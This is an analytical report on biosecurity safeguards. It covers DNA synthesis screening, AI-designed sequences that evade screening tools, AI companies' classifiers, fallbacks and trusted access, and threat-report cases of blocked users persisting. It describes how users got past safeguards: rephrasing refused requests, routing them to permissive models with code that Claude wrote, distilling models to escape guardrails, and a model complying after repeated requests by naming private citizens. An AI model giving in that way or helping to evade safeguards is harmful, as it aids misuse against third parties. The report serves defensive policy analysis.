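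Even companies that screen can reach different decisions about the same order. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that suppliers were each compiling their own lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer might try several suppliers, hoping one would accept the order. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had written common screening rules partly to prevent this. Its members include American companies and large Chinese ones, so some cooperation has been possible without a treaty.

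Common rules help, but it may matter just as much whether companies warn one another about suspicious orders. In a hypothetical example, five suppliers each have a 90 percent chance of stopping a dangerous order, and their mistakes are independent. A customer who can try all five has a 41 percent chance that at least one will fill it. If the first supplier to refuse him warns the others and they refuse him too, he succeeds only if the first supplier he tries makes a mistake. That cuts his chance by about three quarters, to 10 percent, without any improvement in the suppliers' software.

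That calculation assumes that suppliers can recognise the same person under another name and that all of them receive the warning. Neither is certain, and Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage companies from sharing information across borders. But the calculation shows why the RAND team wants to combine warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. An AI company may see only an odd series of questions and a supplier only an odd order, but someone who sees both has much better grounds for an investigation.

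If an attacker switches to a supplier that doesn't screen, that supplier may be slower, more expensive, or reluctant to ship abroad to a stranger. Some attackers won't know which companies screen, and they risk exposing themselves by asking. Partial screening can therefore deter some people, even though it leaves a gap for those who look for one. Nobody has published the kind of before-and-after comparison that crime researchers use to measure displacement, so the size of this effect is unknown.

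### Tests with AI-designed sequences

Besides changing supplier, an attacker could get past the chokepoint by using AI to design dangerous sequences that the screening software doesn't recognise. A team led by Microsoft tested this on software that DNA suppliers use and published the results in *Science* in 2025. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that, for every protein tested, some of the AI-generated versions got past at least one screening system. The team then developed a fix, after which the software flagged 97 percent of such versions.

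In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four repaired systems a harder version of the test, with 5,505 sequences they should flag and 1,036 they should let through. Two performed well without further changes and exceeded the requirements of the 2024 American framework. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better.

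The systems still differed widely. Wittmann and colleagues scored each one on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means it sorted every sequence correctly and 0 is no better than guessing. In one demanding setting, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. They warn that a system that recognises traditional threats well may do worse on heavily engineered ones, so a supplier may have to decide which weakness matters more.

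It is encouraging that the developers fixed a serious weakness once they knew about it, but the tests probably don't show how many dangerous orders would actually succeed. The team used a computer to judge which altered proteins were likely to work. In a separate laboratory study of harmless proteins, the AI design tools didn't seem good enough to produce versions that both kept working and escaped the repaired software. An attacker might therefore get an order through and find that it is useless.

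However, a repair protects only the suppliers that install it, and these tests provide no evidence about companies that don't screen. Several members of the team work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, so they know the systems well but have an interest in showing that screening works. Even so, they expect sequence-matching software to become less effective as design tools improve, and they say that no system that predicts what a sequence does is ready for everyday use.

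### Biological design tools

The AI systems in these tests were biological design tools rather than chatbots. These specialised models learn from data about genes, proteins or viruses and propose new ones. They generally have fewer safeguards than the general-purpose assistants from large AI companies, so an assistant's refusal may not matter to someone who can get a design from a specialised tool instead.

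Whether anyone can restrict a tool depends largely on who controls it. Guerra told Axios that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies keep many of their tools and data private, which already limits access. Openly available tools and data, including those from universities, are more concerning, for the same reason that open-weight models are.

Barriers built into biological tools have worked poorly so far. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated safeguards meant to stop AI agents from helping non-experts use advanced tools, and found them ineffective against current agents. This weakens the hope that a specialised tool can stay easy for scientists to use and still be out of reach for novices with an AI assistant. The finding doesn't rule out other kinds of protection, and *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable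 Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists filters for biological design tools among the seven strategies most worth pursuing.

Guerra proposes restricting some of the data that developers use to train the tools. The most sensitive datasets combine the genetic sequences of viruses with laboratory measurements of their properties. Under a tiered system, anyone could use most biological data, but only legitimate scientists could get the datasets with the most potential for misuse. This could slow the development of better tools, but it wouldn't affect tools and data already in circulation.

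Guerra accepts that restrictions of this kind could slow down research that saves lives, and says the policy needs careful thought. American policymakers treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, but biology has mostly developed in the open. Scientists use data about viruses to track outbreaks and develop vaccines, and those who have to wait for permission during an epidemic may lose valuable time.

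The line between AI assistants and design tools is also becoming less clear. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. Someone who knows how to use a design tool without safeguards can therefore get part of what a guarded assistant withholds.

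An attacker still has to turn a design into material, so weak safeguards on design tools matter less where screening is good. But better tools might make it easier both to produce a design and to get it past screening. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting a usable design and a 0.1 chance of getting it past screening, so his chance of doing both is 0.01. If a better tool doubles each chance, his chance of doing both quadruples to 0.04. Repairing the screening software to restore the original 0.1 would halve that to 0.02, even without new safeguards on the tool.

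### Is the physical chokepoint eroding?

Mehta and Hopkins report that the organisation Sentinel Bio evaluated more than 200 physical chokepoints other than DNA screening, then decided to put more effort into screening. Politicians from both American parties support screening, as do many of the companies that would have to do it. The chief executives of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls screening a concrete starting point because it is already near a material chokepoint.

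CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of known threats are inadequate if AI lets people easily design new organisms. It says this ability was well beyond the most advanced AI systems of the time, but possibly closer than it seemed. Efforts to add more sequences to the lists are at an early stage, and slow, uneven data collection could cause the lists to fall behind.

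Guerra adds that some advanced actors can obtain biological material without commercial suppliers, and that others have enough expertise to manage without AI. Almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have used substances such as anthrax and ricin, which don't cause contagious illness. Screening is therefore an obstacle on only some routes to biological harm. Guerra would apply the same rules to sales of machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, because customers could otherwise buy one to avoid screening.

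The critics' strongest evidence is about matching sequences against a list, which is only one way to check an order. At the same point, a supplier can also use software that predicts what a sequence does, or learn more about its customers. Asking who the customer is and why he wants the DNA remains useful when AI designs a new protein, although forged credentials could defeat these checks. *The time window before biological AI spreads* suggests giving evaluators early access to new biological models, so that they can strengthen defences before others can use the models. It warns that assessing biological risks may take weeks or months, often longer than fixing a software flaw.

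Companies that don't screen orders are a more serious problem than flaws in screening software, because better software doesn't close these gaps. Like the American shutdown of two methamphetamine suppliers, screening at only some companies blocks those sources but doesn't stop an attacker who can buy dangerous DNA elsewhere. Suppliers can fix their software in months, as the Microsoft-led tests showed, but extending the rules to all their competitors depends on legislatures in many countries.

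The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investing in screening that adapts to new threats, along with disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, methods for tracing pathogens and safeguards on AI models. Surveillance and countermeasures would help even against an attacker who never bought DNA or asked an AI model for help. They also help against natural epidemics, so the investment would be useful even without an attack.

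## What do AI companies' safeguards block, and what do they let through by design?

A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences. An AI company has no equivalent list of dangerous questions, so it has to describe a forbidden category in words and train its safeguards to recognise it. Anything outside the category gets through even if the safeguards work perfectly, because the company never intended to block it.

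Anthropic says it separates permitted from forbidden biology content with a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it creates training examples that follow the rules and trains a classifier on them. The classifier still makes mistakes, either blocking permitted content (a false positive) or letting forbidden content through (a false negative).

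Anthropic wants to block content that is clearly harmful or dual-use. Its classifier also blocks some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin. This margin can be narrower if the classifier is better at distinguishing, for example, a patient's question from a poisoner's. So a company may block fewer requests because its classifier has improved, or because the company has decided that some dual-use content is safe enough to allow. A better classifier mainly helps legitimate users, but allowing more dual-use content also helps malicious users.

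### The layers of a biological safeguard

Classifiers are one of several kinds of safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five groups in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

| Group | Example | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing weapons-related text from the training data | Dangerous abilities can emerge from data that looks harmless |
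| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse | Further training can undo it |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers and account monitoring | They can block legitimate science |
| Access control | Identity checks and gradual release | Impostors can use stolen identities |
| Ecosystem support | Helping DNA suppliers screen orders | Some suppliers don't screen |

Every Frontier Model Forum member's published safety framework mentions refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. Many other techniques are experimental. One proposed technique is to give suspicious users slower or less useful answers without telling them. Users who don't know that a safeguard has stopped them have less reason to look for help elsewhere, but the Forum warns that a mistake could badly mislead a legitimate researcher.

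The Forum, the companies' own industry body, also suggests that monitoring could sometimes replace refusals, because refusing outright may encourage malicious actors to "diversify their attack strategy" and make misuse less visible. It offers no evidence of how often this displacement happens.

The Forum recommends combining layers that fail independently. If two independent layers each miss 10 percent of malicious requests, together they miss only 1 percent. But layers built by one company often follow the same definition of what is forbidden. If 8 of those 10 percentage points are requests about subjects the company chose not to restrict, both layers let them all through, and together they miss at least 8 percent. Adding more layers with the same definition can block more requests about restricted subjects, but requests about unrestricted subjects will still get through.

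Only the ecosystem measures still affect an attacker who switches to another company's model. The Forum acknowledges that a developer's own safeguards may eventually become obsolete if others train equally capable models without safeguards.

### A boundary drawn with novices in mind

Before 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers covered a "narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries", according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The selection was narrow because of the company's main concern at the time, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* in May 2025 as "uplifting a novice terrorist" to make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could.

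Anthropic later split the risk between two thresholds, described in *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's April 2026 assessment of an earlier model. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to produce a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

A narrow boundary suits the lower threshold but is a poor fit for the higher one. A novice who wants to copy a known weapon will probably have to ask about that weapon, and a company can refuse those questions without hindering many scientists, because few need the answers. A skilled biologist working on something new can ask questions that also come up in vaccine research or drug development, and a classifier trained to look for known weapons isn't trained to block those questions.

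Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow selection was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of the same class as Fable 5 did better than specialised protein models at a gene therapy research task that Anthropic had not trained them for. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

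If powerful actors account for most of the danger, as in the risk chain model, a safeguard aimed only at novices may stop most people who try to misuse a model without preventing most of the expected harm. A broader safeguard blocks more of the questions that well-resourced groups ask, but it may hinder these groups less than it hinders novices because they can get help elsewhere.

### Claude Fable 5's wide boundary

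When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safeguards redirected most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This broad restriction was partly a temporary measure. Anthropic explained that it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed it by weeks or months.

Soon after Fable 5's release, a technique for bypassing its safeguards prompted a US government export control directive, and Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

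On 7 August Anthropic updated the biology classifier, and in its tests biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The change mostly affected everyday questions, such as those about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. These are probably much more common than research questions, so the drop doesn't mean that 85 percent of the restricted topics were opened up. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figure for how much it misses.

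Anthropic's next change to its cybersecurity safeguards allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions, partly because of this change. The safeguards continued to redirect requests for the later step of developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of those vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it, but Anthropic had decided that the benefit to defenders justified allowing it.

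| Version | Biology requests that fall back | Cybersecurity requests that fall back |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Most requests, including chemistry | Exploits and offensive tasks in general |
| August update | Dual-use research | Not part of the update |
| Fable 5.1, September | Life science research and development | Exploits, penetration testing and some vulnerability scanning |
| Fable 5.2, November | Many requests, sent to Opus 5 | Many requests, sent to Opus 4.8 |

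The boundary is still wide in the current version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that Opus models will answer many questions on biology and cybersecurity, and that teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for different safeguards.

Anthropic keeps this boundary even though it judges that its models haven't reached the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that judgement but wants to know what result would have changed it. He quotes an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario said that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants' estimates of their own uplift are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without the model, but the results give some support both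 to Anthropic's caution and to its judgement that the threshold hasn't been reached.

### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic's apps rerun a blocked request on an Opus model and notify the user. Companies that build Anthropic's models into their own software have to set up this fallback themselves, or the blocked request stops there. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*.

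A fallback is much better than a refusal for legitimate users, because they still get an answer. But it also gives malicious users whatever help the weaker model will provide, so it relies on that model being less capable and having its own safeguards. The difference in ability can be small. In one of Anthropic's protein design tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off, while the company's strongest model scored 85.1 percent. Biology requests go to the older Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5, but the weaker model's own safeguards matter more when the gap is this narrow.

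Fable's classifiers also screen for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic worries that the copy could be released to the public without suitable safeguards. The company is trying to prevent such a substitute from being created, which would protect people even from attackers who never use Claude.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI's published framework lists general techniques: training the model to be harmless, filtering its training data or making it unlearn dangerous knowledge, training it to resist attempts to fool it, and monitoring its inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind's framework also includes refusal training and automated monitoring. But the Frontier Model Forum, to which Google DeepMind's parent company belongs, notes that its members' frameworks don't specify which techniques suit biological risks or how to apply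 them.

The frameworks alone therefore don't show whether two companies would block the same request. This matters for displacement because an attacker who switches chatbots is looking for one that will answer what another blocked. If Anthropic sends a virology question to a weaker model and a rival's best model answers it, the attacker doesn't need to defeat either company's safeguards. Publishing the broad categories of blocked requests would let outsiders check for such gaps, although a very detailed account could also help attackers find them.

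OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the company's treatment of dual-use cases as conservative and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI also has a separate version of its model for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's benchmark comparisons.

### Trusted access

Trusted access means that a company gives verified users capabilities it blocks for the public. The company considers who is asking as well as what they ask, which helps when a pharmacologist and someone planning a poisoning would use the same words.

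In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers after manually checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed the company's policies and had good information security. It now offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which is for everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions and is for vetted organisations. Separate verification programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets looser safeguards for biology but not for hacking, so someone who stole the biologist's account would still face the hacking safeguards.

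OpenAI's life science programme is similar. It accepts selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it, and assesses their governance, biosafety and security before giving them a less restricted service. Both companies rely on institutions to supervise their own staff. This seems sensible, but it makes access hardest for independent researchers and small laboratories without the required paperwork.

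Access also took time. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join within weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programmes as recently expanded. How much a wide boundary hinders scientists depends a good deal on how long they wait for an exemption.

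Trusted access also gives attackers a new target. Someone denied help by the public model might impersonate a scientist, steal an account or recruit an employee of a vetted organisation, as cocaine traffickers did at the port of Rotterdam. These methods are harder than opening another chatbot and leave more evidence. By default, Anthropic requires Claude Mythos 5.2 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can review suspicious activity.

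### The price of a wide boundary

According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a drug discovery tool, and AI researchers quickly objected when they learned it would redirect biology and chemistry questions. Even after the August update, Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

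Early data suggested that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved any fallback. Most users never notice the safeguards, but a virologist may run into them all day and can lose substantial help as a result. Mythos 5.1, for example, designed proteins that attached to their targets nearly half of the time, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical in the field.

Safeguards also hinder security work. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published while Fable 5 was unavailable, describes the dilemma that the same tools help defenders and attackers. Two versions of Claude, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them gives a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce performance. On one coding test that includes plenty of ordinary work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, a loss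 of about five percentage points.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing harm and obstructing legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio.

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm a measure prevents divided by the share of that benefit it destroys. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this fraction, but its formula matches the one given here.) If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the harm the measure prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys.

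In an example with invented numbers, users ask a model a million legitimate biology questions, each worth $1 to society, and ten malicious ones, each with an expected harm of $50,000. The Value Ratio is the total expected harm of $500,000 divided by the total legitimate value of $1 million, or 0.5. A narrow classifier blocks 60 percent of the malicious questions and 1 percent of the legitimate ones, so it prevents $300,000 of harm and loses $10,000 of value. The Targetedness Ratio is 60 percent divided by 1 percent, or 60. The product of the two ratios is 30, which means the classifier prevents $30 of harm for every $1 of value lost.

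A wide classifier blocks 95 percent of the malicious questions and 80 percent of the legitimate ones. It prevents $475,000 of harm but costs $800,000, a ratio of about 0.6. For a company that already has the narrow classifier, switching to the wide one prevents another $175,000 of harm but costs another $790,000. That is why companies block only a narrow range of questions on most subjects.

If each malicious question had an expected harm of $500,000 instead, widening the boundary would prevent an extra $1.75 million of harm for the same $790,000. Anthropic makes this kind of argument for its launch settings, saying that the harm from biological misuse could be catastrophic. But nobody knows the expected harm to within a factor of ten, and in this example a tenfold difference changes whether widening the boundary is worthwhile.

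Displacement reduces the benefit of widening the boundary. If blocked attackers find substitutes that do three quarters of the expected harm (d × h = 0.75), widening it prevents only about $440,000 of extra harm, less than the extra cost of $790,000. If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model whose answers preserve three quarters of the value for legitimate users, the extra cost falls to about $200,000. The wider boundary is then worthwhile again, as long as the weaker model doesn't give attackers anything better than the substitutes they already had.

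Trusted access improves the tradeoff in the same way, by answering otherwise blocked questions for people who can show why they are asking. Anderljung and Hazell suggested a similar approval process in 2023 for researchers who need output that a drug discovery tool would normally withhold.

### What each boundary leaves unguarded

A narrow safeguard leaves open the other steps of the route it guards, as well as other routes to a similar harm. An attacker can avoid the blocked step only by taking another route, so the substitution argument is most persuasive when a company blocks help with known weapons but leaves the rest of advanced biology open. A capable attacker could then switch to another plan without encountering the safeguard again.

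A wide boundary reduces the model's help with many biological routes, including ones the company hasn't thought of, so the company doesn't have to predict which one an attacker will choose.

But a wide boundary around biology doesn't stop attackers from turning to a different kind of harm or using another developer's model. It also gives honest scientists a reason to switch to models with fewer restrictions. If many do, malicious users of those models will have more legitimate traffic to hide in, and developers will have a commercial reason to keep their own boundaries narrow.

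A wide block can also make suspicious people harder to notice. In the invented example, about one in 1,700 questions blocked by the narrow classifier is malicious, compared with about one in 84,000 for the wide classifier, because almost every biologist triggers it. A company can avoid this by using a wide classifier to choose which model answers and a much narrower one to choose which accounts a person should review.

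## What have blocked users been seen to do next?

An AI company can sometimes see what a blocked user does next, because a user it has refused or banned may come back, whereas crime researchers usually have to guess what a burglar does after a good lock stops him. The most detailed public record of this is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from hacking and propaganda to biology and conventional weapons.

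Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they show what some blocked users do but not how many do it. They also reveal little about how people react to Claude Fable's wide biology boundary, because apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos.

### Five biology cases

The people in the five biology cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their research could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic investigated them because they got around its regional restrictions, concealed what they were doing, or had links to state or military programmes. Scientists may try another model after a refusal just to get their work done, so these cases are only indirect evidence of what people who intend harm would do.

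The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Its developers knew customers disliked refusals, so they had built in a switch that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

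Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and they tested it to make sure sensitive requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

This is a clear case of blocked requests moving to another model. The switch took no effort from the platform's customers, who didn't have to find a second model or learn to use it. Such inconveniences make some offenders give up. The switch resembles Fable's fallback, except that here the developers chose the substitute for its willingness to answer. Anthropic doesn't report how good the substitute's answers were, so nobody can tell how useful the help still was. The block also alerted Anthropic, which might not otherwise have found the platform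 when it did.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. All the exchanges were with Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

If that is right, the safeguard left the researcher with a considerably worse helper, which is what a company hopes for when it can't stop someone altogether. However, Anthropic doesn't say that the researcher tried a stronger model and was refused, so they may have chosen a weak model for other reasons, such as price. The word "clerical" also fits poorly with Anthropic's own account, in which Claude helped to design studies, interpret data and decide which experiments to run first, though a weak model may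 do those things badly. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that its safeguards limited the damage, and outsiders can't check its judgement because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

The classifiers hardly interfered with the other three cases, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from copying known weapons. A customer of another reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. A fourth researcher built a collection of venom molecules, mainly to find painkillers and other drugs. A fifth, who redesigned toxins for a national research programme, asked Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxins and viral proteins the work involved.

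These three cases aren't evidence of displacement, because Anthropic doesn't report that any of the researchers turned to this work after a safeguard blocked something else. They were probably doing what they had planned all along. Their cases show that a narrow boundary leaves valuable dual-use work open to state programmes.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that it can offer its most advanced biological abilities safely only through trusted access, because a classifier can't detect a skilled scientist's intent. Trusted access would limit what Claude contributes to such work, but it wouldn't have stopped the platform in the first case from sending its customers' questions to another developer's model.

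### Asking the same model again

In Anthropic's other cases, many refused users kept using Claude and changed their requests. They are like the burglar in the locksmith example who goes back to the same locksmith and asks for something slightly different.

Some blocked users kept making requests, and sometimes Claude complied. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After further requests, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards failed in this case. A technology company in Istanbul that sold a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the system. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a group developing phishing tools, but its safeguards were less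 consistent with the group's later requests.

In another case, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for claims from anonymous sources. That may have been less dangerous for those people, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the new version still identified them.

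Other companies have seen similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking malware developers who, after ChatGPT refused their requests, asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developers probably assembled the pieces elsewhere, but it found no evidence that they gained abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that some Gemini users gave a false reason for a request in the hope of getting an answer.

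Determined users unsurprisingly try asking again first, since it takes only seconds. But these cases probably make asking again look more common than it is, because a company sees a user's later requests only if the user stays on its service.

### Moving to another company's model

The best evidence that anyone chose a model for its weaker safeguards is the case of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. It wanted to train its own model on the answers of American models that are good at cybersecurity. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable after the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu's employees then continued the copying with two other models, one from a rival American company, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

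Melissa Ruzzi, who directs AI at the security company AppOmni, told TechInformed that this kind of copying may be a response to safeguards. As companies add guardrails, she expects attackers to try to extract models so they can use them without guardrails. Zhipu's case only partly supports her argument. The company did look for weaker safeguards, but it was trying to improve a commercial product, and an ordinary criminal would find it much harder to train a model.

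OpenAI banned the people behind an influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic exposed an operation by the same people on Claude in 2025. OpenAI calls this a striking example of how attackers can "hop between models". The timing suggests displacement but doesn't prove that they moved to Claude because of the ban. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) concludes more cautiously that they were using both companies' models.

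OpenAI said only that it increasingly saw people who appeared to use several models. In one case, a group asked ChatGPT about automating its phishing with the Chinese model DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group had done so. Axios went further than OpenAI, reporting that foreign adversaries typically planned their operations with ChatGPT and then carried them out with other models.

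People also use several models for reasons unrelated to refusals. A Russian propaganda operation used ChatGPT to write instructions for what was probably another company's video generator. A fraud built around fake dating apps used Claude for the conversations, an image model for the pictures, and a small model to suggest replies for the human staff. Someone who already has accounts with several companies can easily switch if one company's model refuses.

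Cisco Talos overgeneralizes when it claims that banned state groups simply moved to models on their own computers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two propaganda campaigns that probably came from China. The operators used ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't allow access from China and capable Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI doesn't know why. The operators may have accepted the risk of a ban because ChatGPT was more convenient or wrote better English.

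Some AI tools sold as independent of the large companies still rely on those companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal service that ran on commercial models, including Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as self-hosted AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* also reports this. Criminals who bought the service to escape the large companies' safeguards were still sending their requests to those companies, which could detect them and cut them off.

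### When a refused user goes quiet

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) documents most of one user's path from a refusal to a substitute for ChatGPT. In mid-October 2025, the user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped asking. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and broadly followed the original plan.

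OpenAI doesn't know what replaced ChatGPT. The user described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models, so the replacement could have been another model or a colleague.

The campaign achieved very little. By late November, none of the videos that OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular image on another site had 108. ChatGPT's refusal probably had little to do with this. In its other cases, OpenAI found that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. The user also reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which is a defence late in the Misuse Chain.

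OpenAI learned all this only because the user came back. Otherwise its records would have shown a refusal and then no further activity, just as they do when someone gives up.

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people who want to do harm, and 40 of them keep trying where the company can see them. If 900 of the others give up and 60 move to private models, 10 percent of the original group have carried on, but if those two numbers are swapped, 94 percent have. In both cases the company's records show 40 persistent users and 960 who never returned, and the company would describe some of the 40 in its threat report.

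So these reports can't show how often safeguards deter people. They are much better evidence that some blocked users persist than that nearly all do. Companies could close part of this gap in the evidence by comparing records. For example, Anthropic found a propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service.

### What a ban can't undo

Combs (2026) reports in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described. This is true in a fairly narrow sense. In its weapons cases, Anthropic defines disruption as banning every account it could link to the people involved. It says this shut down the whole operation, but the biology platform was back within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba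 was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. OpenAI also finds that large scam centres very often try to start again after a ban.

A ban also can't take back finished work. Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases include a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but by the time of the ban, the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude.

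The toolkit is probably only a partial substitute. A simulation can help engineers test a design, but it can't write the next version of the software or discuss a failed launch. The ban therefore took away only part of the group's help. The people in the weapons cases also had expertise and access to hardware before they came to Claude, so even losing all AI help would have slowed them down more than it stopped them.

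In another case, a defence researcher in China used Claude to build 12 versions of software for planning attacks on air defences. The researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to it. The researcher had this substitute from the start but still did much of the work with Claude, which suggests that Claude was better at it, though Anthropic doesn't compare the two. The ban took away whatever advantage Claude had over the self-hosted model, and that advantage will shrink if self-hosted models catch up.

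Anthropic's ban had even less effect on a surveillance system in Mali. A consultant working with the country's intelligence service used Claude to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs entirely on local models. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but not the platform.

In cases like this, how much a ban prevents depends largely on how early the company notices. A ban in the first week of a software project may prevent most of the help, but once the software has been delivered, it prevents only the updates. A refusal has the advantage of coming before the model has given any help, and the blocked grant application shows that it can also prompt an investigation.

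### Cyberattacks

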